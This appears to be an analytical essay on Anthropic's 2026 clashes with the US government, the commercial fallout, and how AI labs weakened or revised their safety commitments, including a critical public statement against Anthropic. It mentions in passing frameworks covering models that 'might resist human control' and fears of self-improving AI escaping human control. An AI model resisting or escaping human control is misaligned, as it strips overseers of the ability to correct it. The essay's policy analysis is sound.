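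Both rulings stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run, but it may not enforce the wider boycott. In their petition for a rehearing, Anthropic's lawyers argue that the appeals ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Samuel Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that he expected the full court to agree to hear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

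### Forecast losses and observed ones

The direct loss was small. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February, which Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* puts at roughly $14 billion. Anthropic has since said that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

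Anthropic feared that the Pentagon's blacklisting would also lose it business from companies that sell to the Pentagon. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales* quotes sworn estimates from March by its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao. He estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk from Pentagon work alone, and that Anthropic could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers. He thought the government's actions could cost the whole business "multiple billions of dollars" that year.

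Rao had a stake in the case, since Anthropic had to show serious harm to win an injunction, and he assumed that the measures would last. The observed losses are much smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a project for the Food and Drug Administration. According to ArcaMax, Anthropic's lawyer said that a financial company had paused negotiations over a $50 million contract. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts, which does not mean that they cancelled.

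Anthropic's annualised revenue then more than tripled, to $47 billion by the end of May. The dispute may have slowed this growth, but customers did not leave in large numbers. The designation under the 2018 act was in force the whole time. The boycott, which was the most dangerous measure, lasted less than a month before Lin suspended it, and nobody knows what a full year of it would have done. So far the appeals judges' assessment has been more accurate than Rao's. In April they described Anthropic's side of the balance as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

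### The June export controls

The Commerce Department's June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks. Nobody has published a figure for the lost sales. At $47 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $2.7 billion from all its products in three weeks. The loss must have been well below that, because the older Claude models stayed on sale and many customers could switch to them.

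Legion LegalTech, a small California company whose Canadian developers were using Fable to build legal software, went to court over the loss of access. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investors' newsletter, says Legion described the harm as existential. Businesses that see this have a practical reason to avoid depending on Claude, whatever they think of Anthropic's politics.

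Anthropic may have helped bring the order on itself. In April it had announced Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme that limited the model to defensive cybersecurity work, and it had briefed senior officials in several agencies before letting outsiders use it. Because Anthropic had told the government that a model was too dangerous for general release, it had weak grounds to complain when the government restricted who could use it. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that anyone who builds something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to take an interest.

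However, officials had heard these warnings in April and responded by asking for access. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos that month, while the Pentagon was still defending the designation in court. The warnings alone don't explain why the order came in June.

Of the government actions that have hurt Anthropic, the order restricting its models is the hardest to link to a refusal. Anthropic argued in June that other companies' models could do the same things. If so, capabilities cannot explain why the government singled it out, which leaves its warnings, its poor relations with the administration, or both as the explanation. If Anthropic was wrong and its models were ahead, the government may simply have restricted the most capable ones. The order also came six weeks before the open-weights letter, so it cannot have been a punishment for not signing.

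Linthicum expected Anthropic and the administration to reconcile within 48 hours, but the models stayed offline for about two more weeks. He thought OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model. If he is right, the order made every lab more cautious about telling officials how capable its models are, and safety testing depends on labs being willing to share that information.

### What Anthropic told investors

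Companies that plan to sell shares to the public must describe the risks to their business. Anthropic's risk section begins on page 26 of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Beatrice Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that the section fills about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages.

Anthropic warned that its "public positions on AI regulation and safety" could bring political backlash or disproportionate regulatory action. Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, lists the possible consequences the company described as investigations, selective application of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions. Anthropic also told investors that it might face enforcement that similar rivals would not. Nolan reports that the company warned the Pentagon dispute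 could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

None of these is a measured loss. Shareholders can sue a company if a risk it didn't disclose materialises, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. SpaceX also told investors that worse relations with the US government could hurt it. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that even where Anthropic described events that had already happened, it wrote only that it "may experience material revenue losses".

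The warning about selective enforcement is plausible after the events of February, but not every government action against Anthropic fits it. Anthropic lists a Federal Trade Commission inquiry among its disputes with Washington. CBS News reported in October that the commission had also subpoenaed OpenAI, which had signed both the Pentagon's terms and the July letter.

Dissent does not seem to have made it much more expensive for Anthropic to raise money from investors. Rao swore in March that the government's actions would have that effect, but in May the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. By late October, Mowshowitz calculates, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. With that much cash, Anthropic can afford to lose a contract or wait out a lawsuit.

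Future shareholders will also find it hard to make Anthropic conform. The co-founders will jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will choose a majority of the board. BP's shareholders faced no such obstacle when they pressed the company to give up its climate targets. Unhappy Anthropic investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to buy computing power or pay staff in stock.

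### Why some customers left

*The Wall Street Journal* reported that summer that some start-up founders had moved from Claude to cheaper open models. Customers had several reasons to leave besides the open-weights letter, although many founders support open models and Anthropic's refusal to sign it annoyed them.

Price is the most important factor, and complaints about it predate the letter. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2 June 2026) quotes an early investor in Anthropic who said that companies were realising how much they spent on Claude. It also cites a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 percent of which reported cost savings from AI of less than 10 percent. Kimi K3 then offered similar performance for much less money. A founder who wanted to punish Anthropic but still needed the best closed model would have gone to OpenAI or Google,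 so a move to a cheap open model suggests that price was the reason.

Anthropic had also begun to compete with companies that built on its models, which gave those companies good reason to buy models elsewhere. Claude Design, for example, does some of the work of the design software that Anthropic's customers sell. Users also complained about hidden limits in Fable 5, and Mowshowitz mentions the model's data-retention terms and dissatisfaction with several other Anthropic models.

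Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter when the letter appeared. Revenue rose by about 45 percent, which Mowshowitz calls disappointing by the company's own standards. He blames the quality of its models relative to OpenAI's and notes claims that demand is seasonal, but doesn't mention the letter as a cause. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, but Luis Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, traces this to $5 billion spent on short-term computing power. Renting that much extra capacity in a hurry suggests that the company wasn't losing its customers.

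This leaves very little to attribute to the letter itself. Some founders may have switched out of irritation, and others may have cited politics for a decision they made on price. A researcher could test for an effect by checking whether signatories cut their spending on Claude more sharply after 24 July than similar companies that did not sign. Anthropic has the data to do this but no obvious reason to publish the result.

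### Attacks and campaign money

Political hostility towards Anthropic predates all of these disputes. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of using fear to capture regulators. Amodei (2025) replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* by listing ways the company had cooperated with the administration. It had praised Trump's AI plan, joined a White House pledge on health care, and offered Claude to federal agencies for $1. He described the proposed moratorium on state AI laws as a single disagreement. This cooperation did little to protect Anthropic. Four months later Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and in September 2026 he mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel".

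These attacks are easy to document, but their effect on Anthropic is hard to measure. They came from people who could hurt the company, and in February they came with an order. Most of the time, though, no contract or rule changed afterwards. In April, less than two months after Trump's outburst, Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials about Mythos, the company's best model, which the administration still wanted.

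Both sides have also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. A lack of money did not limit the donation, which was about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in one later quarter.

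Not all of this is a penalty for dissent. Leading the Future's backers wanted to elect friendly legislators whatever Anthropic did, and they organised before the Pentagon dispute and the letter. But Anthropic's opponents may make candidates afraid to support AI regulation, which would reduce the company's influence rather than its revenue. Anthropic told investors that it expects to keep backing political groups and speaking out.

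Anthropic also gave up revenue voluntarily. In 2025 it stopped selling its services to companies under Chinese control, which Amodei said no other frontier lab had done. He has estimated the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, more than the entire Pentagon agreement was worth.

### What Anthropic gained

On 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's US store, according to LightSource. The timing leaves little doubt that the announcement caused the rise, but the gain is easy to overrate because most of the new users paid nothing. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that businesses provide 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and more than 1,000 of them pay over $1 million a year. They buy mainly because Claude is good at their work, especially programming.

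Organisations that often disagree with Anthropic also defended it. In April, TechNet and other trade associations filed a brief supporting the company, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). TechNet had opposed both California safety bills that Anthropic eventually supported. Chamber of Progress, which had opposed the first, joined civil liberties groups and the libertarian Cato Institute in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

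The trade associations were also defending themselves. They told Lin that their members had suffered terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and feared that the government could do the same to them without "findings or process". Their support shows that a holdout can find allies when its punishment threatens others too, but not that they agreed with Anthropic about autonomous weapons. Employees at other companies came closer to agreeing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes staff at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urging their employers to refuse the Pentagon's terms too. This goodwill could help Anthropic hire researchers, but it did not stop OpenAI or Google from signing.

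Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, argues that by July the company was both the most isolated lab in the industry and the most valuable start-up in the world, and that the two were connected. They probably are, but either could have caused the other. Dissent may have won Anthropic some customers and staff who value caution. It seems more likely that the company's commercial success came first and allowed it to bear the consequences of dissent, because revenue was already growing fast before February. Amodei reported in October 2025 that it had risen sevenfold in nine months.

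### Whether a smaller lab could have paid

If a lab with $150 million in annual revenue had held the same Pentagon agreement, losing $100 million a year would have cost it two-thirds of its income, compared with less than 1 percent for Anthropic. The lab would have needed new investors immediately, while the government was calling it a danger to the country.

The boycott would have been even worse. Frontier labs rent computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which sell to the Pentagon. Read literally, Hegseth's announcement required them to drop Anthropic the same day. Amazon and Google had strong reasons to keep dealing with Anthropic, because they had invested billions of dollars in it and earned a good deal from its business. A supplier might well have dropped a small lab rather than find out how literally Hegseth meant it. Lin's injunction came 27 days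 after the announcement, and a lab cut off by its suppliers would have had no computing power until then.

Anthropic also had models the government wanted. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and agencies sought access to Mythos within weeks of the ban. Officials would have had little reason to keep negotiating with a lab whose model they could easily replace.

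A small lab has the advantage of attracting little attention. Safe Superintelligence stayed off the July letter without any trouble, and a lab that sells nothing to the government has no contract to lose. But such a lab has little influence over the rest of the industry. The Pentagon dispute may therefore deter other companies more than one would expect from Anthropic's modest losses, because most of them could not have survived the same treatment.

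## Whether labs' own safety commitments weaken under pressure

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development unilaterally on 24 February 2026, five months before Microsoft published the open-weights letter. Frontier labs constantly face several kinds of pressure, so when a commitment weakens, the lab will nearly always be under pressure at the time. That overlap alone doesn't show that the pressure caused the change.

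A lab may weaken a safety commitment for at least five reasons. It may be yielding to pressure to conform. It may fear losing ground to faster rivals. A government may demand the change. The lab may have made the commitment hoping that laws would soon bind everyone, and dropped it when the laws didn't come. Or the commitment may have been so badly drafted that people who cared about its purpose would have rewritten it anyway.

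| Cause | When the lab weakens a commitment | What it weakens | Which labs do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity pressure | Soon after its peers unite against its position | Whatever makes it stand out, including cheap public statements | The lab furthest from its peers |
| Commercial competition | When a rival is catching up, or just before a rule would delay a product | Pauses and slow tests, while reports survive | All labs near the frontier, including those that sign everything |
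| Government pressure | After a threat or an order | Whatever the government objected to | Labs that depend on the government |
| Absence of regulation | After hopes of a law fade | Promises that achieve little unless rivals make them too | Labs that had promised the most |
| Honest correction | After experience exposes a fault | The faulty rule, which gets a replacement with the same purpose | Labs with the most detailed rules |

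Competition and the absence of regulation are hard to separate, because a faster rival threatens a careful lab mainly when no law slows the rival down too. The last column can also mislead, because only a lab that has promised something specific can visibly retreat from it. A lab that promises to "consider appropriate measures" can become less careful for years without revising that promise, so a count of retreats will make the labs with the clearest promises look worst.

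### Anthropic's pause promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their capabilities were, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic's safety commitment always allowed exceptions, and the conditions for them broadened over time. In 2023 the company foresaw loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it said it might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the risk publicly and press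 the US government to regulate.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned an earlier exception for competitors' behavior into the general rule. Its appendix on competitors broadly commits the company to hold back when it is clearly ahead and to match rivals' safeguards when those are strong. The company no longer promises to stop if it is level with careless rivals.

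| Subject | Before February 2026 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for the next model | Pause, with an exception for reckless rivals | Hold back only on conditions that depend on rivals |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Requirements for each safety level | Recommendations for the industry, and a roadmap of Anthropic's own goals |
| Evidence about risk | Tests against capability thresholds | Risk reports, with rules for outside review |
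| Internal governance | A responsible officer and a channel for reporting breaches | Much the same |

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change besides the collective action problem. Its tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but they also didn't show danger clearly enough to persuade anyone else to act. The political mood in Washington had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for the most capable models, particularly security against state hackers, might be impossible for any single company to achieve alone. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that it would easily pass them, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

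The first and last of these reasons are claims that the change was an honest correction, and the second is that regulation is absent. None of them mentions conformity, though few companies would admit to conforming.

An earlier and smaller retreat fits the competition explanation better. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its security measures for the third safety level had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. The timing makes the change look like a concession to the release schedule. But Anthropic may instead have learned what the rule demanded when it first had to follow it, so the timing alone doesn't show why it made the change.

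### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Under the first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, released in December 2023, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. The April 2025 version reduced the risk levels to two, "high" and "critical", and removed persuasion from the tracked categories of severe risk. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

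OpenAI attached conditions to that clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". These conditions limit what OpenAI can do, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Google DeepMind has both weakened and strengthened its safety framework. The February 2025 revision included a warning that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2025, the company added a category for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and expanded its treatment of models that might resist human control.

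xAI had little to weaken. Its August 2025 framework replaced a draft from February and was more specific, so on paper this was an improvement. But the numbers it chose were lenient. One criterion for release was that a model should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty.

The order of these revisions counts against the idea that Anthropic weakened its commitments to match its rivals'. Anthropic had a clause about careless rivals in October 2024, four months before Google DeepMind's revision and six months before OpenAI's. The three labs may have noticed the same problem independently. If any of them copied another, the evidence suggests that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic, whose example made such a clause easier to defend.

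### The SaferAI assessment

The non-profit SaferAI has compared the frameworks more systematically. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, it includes the supporting passages, the reasoning, and a suggested improvement.

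Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most of the companies could have tripled their scores by adopting practices that others in the group already had.

| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
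| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The widest gap was in governance, where companies could most easily borrow practices from other industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. If conformity pressure among labs were strong and favored more restraint, one would expect such easily borrowed practices to have spread quickly, but they had not.

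Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They looked at revisions that made commitments vaguer or less demanding, and at how those revisions affected the scores. Their complaint is partly about record-keeping. If a company doesn't list its changes or give reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat, or an honest correction from the other causes in the first table.

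They also found that several companies measure the risk of their own models relative to what competitors have already released, which helps explain how retreats might spread. Suppose three labs each have safeguards that stop 99 percent of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50 percent. Each of the three could then drop to 60 percent, remain more careful than the fourth, and argue that it had added little to the existing danger. Each might be right about its own contribution. But if the fourth lab later improved its safeguards or withdrew its model, the other three would still have weak safeguards and would no longer have that justification for them.

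Stelling and colleagues warn that these scores are based on documented commitments, which may not reflect actual practice. They also note that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved judgement. The study came out before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the company's 34 percent applies to a version that still contained the pause.

### When a promise becomes a liability

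Regulation can give a lab a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Before the law took effect in January 2026, a lab that broke a promise risked only embarrassment. Since then, a lab that promises to pause and then carries on could be fined, a risk it could avoid by not making the promise.

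A million dollars is trivial for Anthropic, but its lawyers would still prefer modest wording. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticised the company for being the first lab to supplement its scaling policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which he says has no binding provisions on models that a company uses only internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's criticisms and a long answer from Amodei, who defended both the compliance framework and the changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility.

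SB 53 addresses the complaint about unexplained revisions by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. But if this duty applies only to the compliance framework, Anthropic may be legally free to revise its more ambitious policy without explanation. It has so far explained its changes to both documents.

The accountability test that Rost applies to AI governance requires that outsiders can observe conduct and that a competent body can demand a justification and impose consequences. Anthropic helps meet the first requirement by publishing marked-up copies that show what changed in each recent version of its policy, but nobody outside the company could have rejected version 3.0.

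### The dates

Pressure to conform is a poor predictor of Anthropic's changes to the policy. The July letter came too late to explain version 3.0, and the retreat one would expect after the letter did not happen. Anthropic had been revising the policy about once a month, with four more versions between February and 8 July 2026. Its list of versions, last updated on 2 December, has none after that, even though Anthropic was the industry's best-known holdout that summer.

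Anthropic didn't soften its lobbying either. Amodei repeated its policy demands in his reply to the letter, and in September the company left ITI. A lab giving way to its peers would have dropped one of its demands, or at least stopped mentioning it.

A slower form of conformity is harder to rule out. By February 2026, the three leading American labs had all added provisions about their rivals' conduct to their safety frameworks, the kind of convergence DiMaggio and Powell's theory predicts. But Anthropic had done so first, and its new structure of roadmap and risk reports was unlike either of the other labs' frameworks.

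Government pressure seems an unlikely reason for Anthropic to have dropped its pause promise, although Version 3.0 took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei. That dispute was over Anthropic's limits on military use, which the company kept, and officials had not asked it to drop the promise. One Anthropic employee who favoured the new structure has also written that he pushed for it for about a year, so the idea was circulating long before the ultimatum.

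The case that competition weakens commitments is much stronger. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 told colleagues and the public that its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to Fortune (2026). He traced this to their belief that no rival would act as responsibly as they would. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, gave a similar account soon after the change. Its newsletter piece *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every lab more reason to loosen its own.

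This differs somewhat from ordinary commercial competition. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment while its revenue and valuation were soaring, unlike BP when it retreated from its climate targets. Anthropic's leaders seem to have feared losing their place at the frontier, which they regard as the source of their influence over safety. Calvin's list includes a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". That belief is convenient for a business, since it lets the company count every commercial success as a contribution to safety, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether someone held it sincerely.

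### Fourteen days alone, sixty with company

If the lack of regulation were the main cause, Anthropic should accept a law imposing the restraint it won't adopt alone. Amodei's recent proposals provide a rough test of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and government power over the pace of development. Amodei suggests that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

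Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of its own as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making later models more capable. This is less than a quarter as long as the wait it proposes that everyone adopt together. The two rules may not cover exactly the same models, but the difference gives some idea of how long Anthropic thinks it can hold back while its rivals remain free to continue.

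Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of a 14-day wait per generation of Claude so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. In his example, AI needs six more generations to reach a decisive level of capability. The waits would then add up to 84 days, and the delay would be shorter if other work continued during them. Häggström wants the labs to stop altogether. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but that depends on its own future beliefs, and there is no trigger that anyone else could check.

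Anthropic's lobbying does not fully match the essay. A draft federal bill that it had shared with Congress leaked in the autumn, and Mowshowitz judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin objected that it would also have made it very hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the bill better. A lab that weakened its promises only because no law bound its rivals should want strict laws, and the draft is some evidence that Anthropic wanted weaker ones than its explanation implies.

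### Correction or retreat

Anthropic can reasonably argue that version 3.0 was a correction, because an honest conditional promise is better than an unconditional one that the company expects to break. If its leaders had privately concluded that they would never stop while rivals raced ahead, the old promise misled anyone who relied on it. Employees may have joined because of it, and legislators may have thought that at least one lab would stop if necessary.

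The argument justifies telling people about the change of mind, but it doesn't show that the change was right. Ambiguous tests could just as easily have been a reason to pause earlier, since a lab that can't tell whether its model is dangerous hasn't shown that it is safe. The lab might have served the same purpose by keeping the pause and defining its trigger better. Version 3.0 did add things the old policy lacked, notably risk reports, but even a thorough and alarming report might not lead to a pause.

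Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, argues that there was little to lose. She says Anthropic's policy always concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing systems, and that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. Anthropic is not publicly known to have stopped a training run because of the old promise, so nobody can prove that the promise ever restrained the company. But it may have led staff to prepare safeguards earlier than they otherwise would have, which would leave no public trace.

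Anthropic's conduct since February complicates both accounts, because after giving up a large promise about an extreme situation, it took several smaller steps that had immediate drawbacks for the company. Less than two months after dropping the pause, it withheld Mythos from general release, which Amodei counts among its costly decisions. He also lists its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled firms and its aggressive filters against biological misuse, which inconvenience legitimate customers. In the autumn, Anthropic unilaterally committed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

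Most of the commitments Anthropic gave up would have mattered only if a model had become too dangerous to continue with, while most of those it kept or added apply in ordinary times. A company responding to competition would choose that combination, because it could lose its lead by pausing but probably won't by using an evaluator. A sincere company might choose it too, if it thought acting alone would achieve nothing in the extreme case. The smaller steps are therefore evidence that Anthropic still cares about safety, but they don't replace the pause.

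### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public attack on the company's reputation for caution. *The MisAnthropic Statement* concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors and employees, although it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

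The roughly 90 signatories were an unusual group. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

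The range of signatories makes the statement striking but harder to interpret. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to halt the race to superintelligence, is very unlikely to object to the missing promise to pause for the same reasons as Verdon. Like the July letter, the statement attracted people who agreed with different parts of it. The signatories also didn't ask Anthropic to restore the promise or take any other specific action, so it is unclear what would have satisfied them.

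In the week of the share sale, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the statement, repeated the accusation that Anthropic had weakened its safety commitments. Constantin reports that the announcement cited the unilateral pause that Anthropic dropped in February. Anthropic's own documents confirm that it dropped the pause, so "weakened" is right on this specific charge.

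Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its safety policy in February, explained it at length and published the old text beside the new, so "quietly" is the wrong word for that change. It better describes some earlier revisions. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the tests for its fourth safety level before it trained models at the third. Later versions dropped this promise, and few people outside the company noticed until around the time Claude Opus 4 was released.

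The charge of hypocrisy has some support in how Anthropic describes itself. In answering the researcher who had resigned, the company pointed to its scaling policy in September 2026. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes that policy as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. This was a fair summary of the policy in 2025, but it omits that the main commitment to slow down had since come to depend on what competitors did.

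Amodei had answered most of these charges the month before, in his reply to Calvin. He agreed that some of the examples were mistakes and said something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism every day. But he argued that the safety measures that had cost Anthropic money over the past year far outweighed Calvin's list. He also said Anthropic had supported SB 53 when this was politically dangerous, and had argued for a stronger version than California passed. In his November essay, he said the purpose of his strategy was to set an example that rivals would have to match, and denied that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

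The two sides disagree partly about which standard to judge Anthropic by. Three senior figures at the Future of Life Institute signed the statement, although the institute's own index ranks Anthropic first among nine developers. The two are compatible because a company can rank first and still score low, as Anthropic did when SaferAI also put it first, with barely a third of the available marks. Amodei compares the company with its competitors and with what it could have earned, while many of the signatories compare it with what they think the danger requires. Anthropic's record of costly decisions cannot settle the second comparison, because a lab can give up a great deal and still build something it cannot control.

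### The groups that did not sign

Hendrycks has reportedly said that some AI safety organisations privately agreed with the statement but were afraid to sign it. If he is right, Anthropic's critics also face pressure to conform, and Anthropic, which held out against its own industry, is one source of that pressure.

There are plausible reasons for such fear, even if nobody at Anthropic threatens anyone. The company hires many safety researchers, and evaluators need its permission to examine its unreleased models. It has also contributed 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. That stock would be worth nearly $50 billion at the valuation investors gave the company in May, and an organisation hoping for even a tiny share would hesitate to call Anthropic reckless.

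Still, the organiser of a statement has as much interest in claiming hidden supporters as a holdout does. The list of signatories is weak evidence for this claim. It includes the leaders of several groups that campaign for a halt to frontier AI development, and these groups have little need of Anthropic's models or goodwill. METR, which evaluates models and needs access to them, is not on the list. But the campaigning groups also object most strongly to what Anthropic does, so the list would look the same if everyone had simply acted on their opinions.

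METR's public record suggests that disagreement explains its absence better than fear does. Mowshowitz reports that in October METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report while affirming that the current risk was low. An organisation too frightened to criticise Anthropic would not have published those doubts, and one that believed the current risk was low might well refuse to sign a flat declaration that the company is unsafe. Fear could still explain the absence of smaller groups with fewer other sources of income. If they wrote to Hendrycks that they agreed before they knew who else would sign, those messages would be much better evidence than his recollection of what they said.

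## How a minority position wins support from rivals

A holdout can also put pressure on its rivals if their employees, customers or regulators ask why they have not taken the same position. On 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic expired, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had been asking their companies to do so.

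### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands. Early on, The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and described all the signatories as verified current employees. About half withheld their names. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the total at nearly 1,000.

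The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. They wanted the same limits on Google's Gemini models.

The signatories of the open letter thought the Pentagon was making each company fear that the other would give in. This strategy, they wrote, "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Whether they were right depends on what a company gains by giving in alone.

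Suppose two labs must each accept or refuse the Pentagon's terms. If both refuse, each gets a payoff of 3, perhaps because the Pentagon then softens its terms. If both accept, each gets 1, and a lab that refuses alone gets 0. If a lab that accepts alone gets 2, each lab does best by copying the other, and it will refuse if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to refuse. A letter that makes each lab more confident that the other will refuse could then be enough to get both to refuse. But if a lab that accepts alone gets 5, because it takes over its rival's contracts, it should accept whatever the other does, and learning that the rival will refuse makes accepting more tempting.

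Events fit the second version better. OpenAI knew that Anthropic had refused and still made its own Pentagon deal, and Google later did the same, so the letter did not get either company to refuse. The employees may have helped bring about the more explicit surveillance wording that OpenAI then added to its contract, but the company was also facing heavy outside criticism.

### What recruits tell the losing bidders

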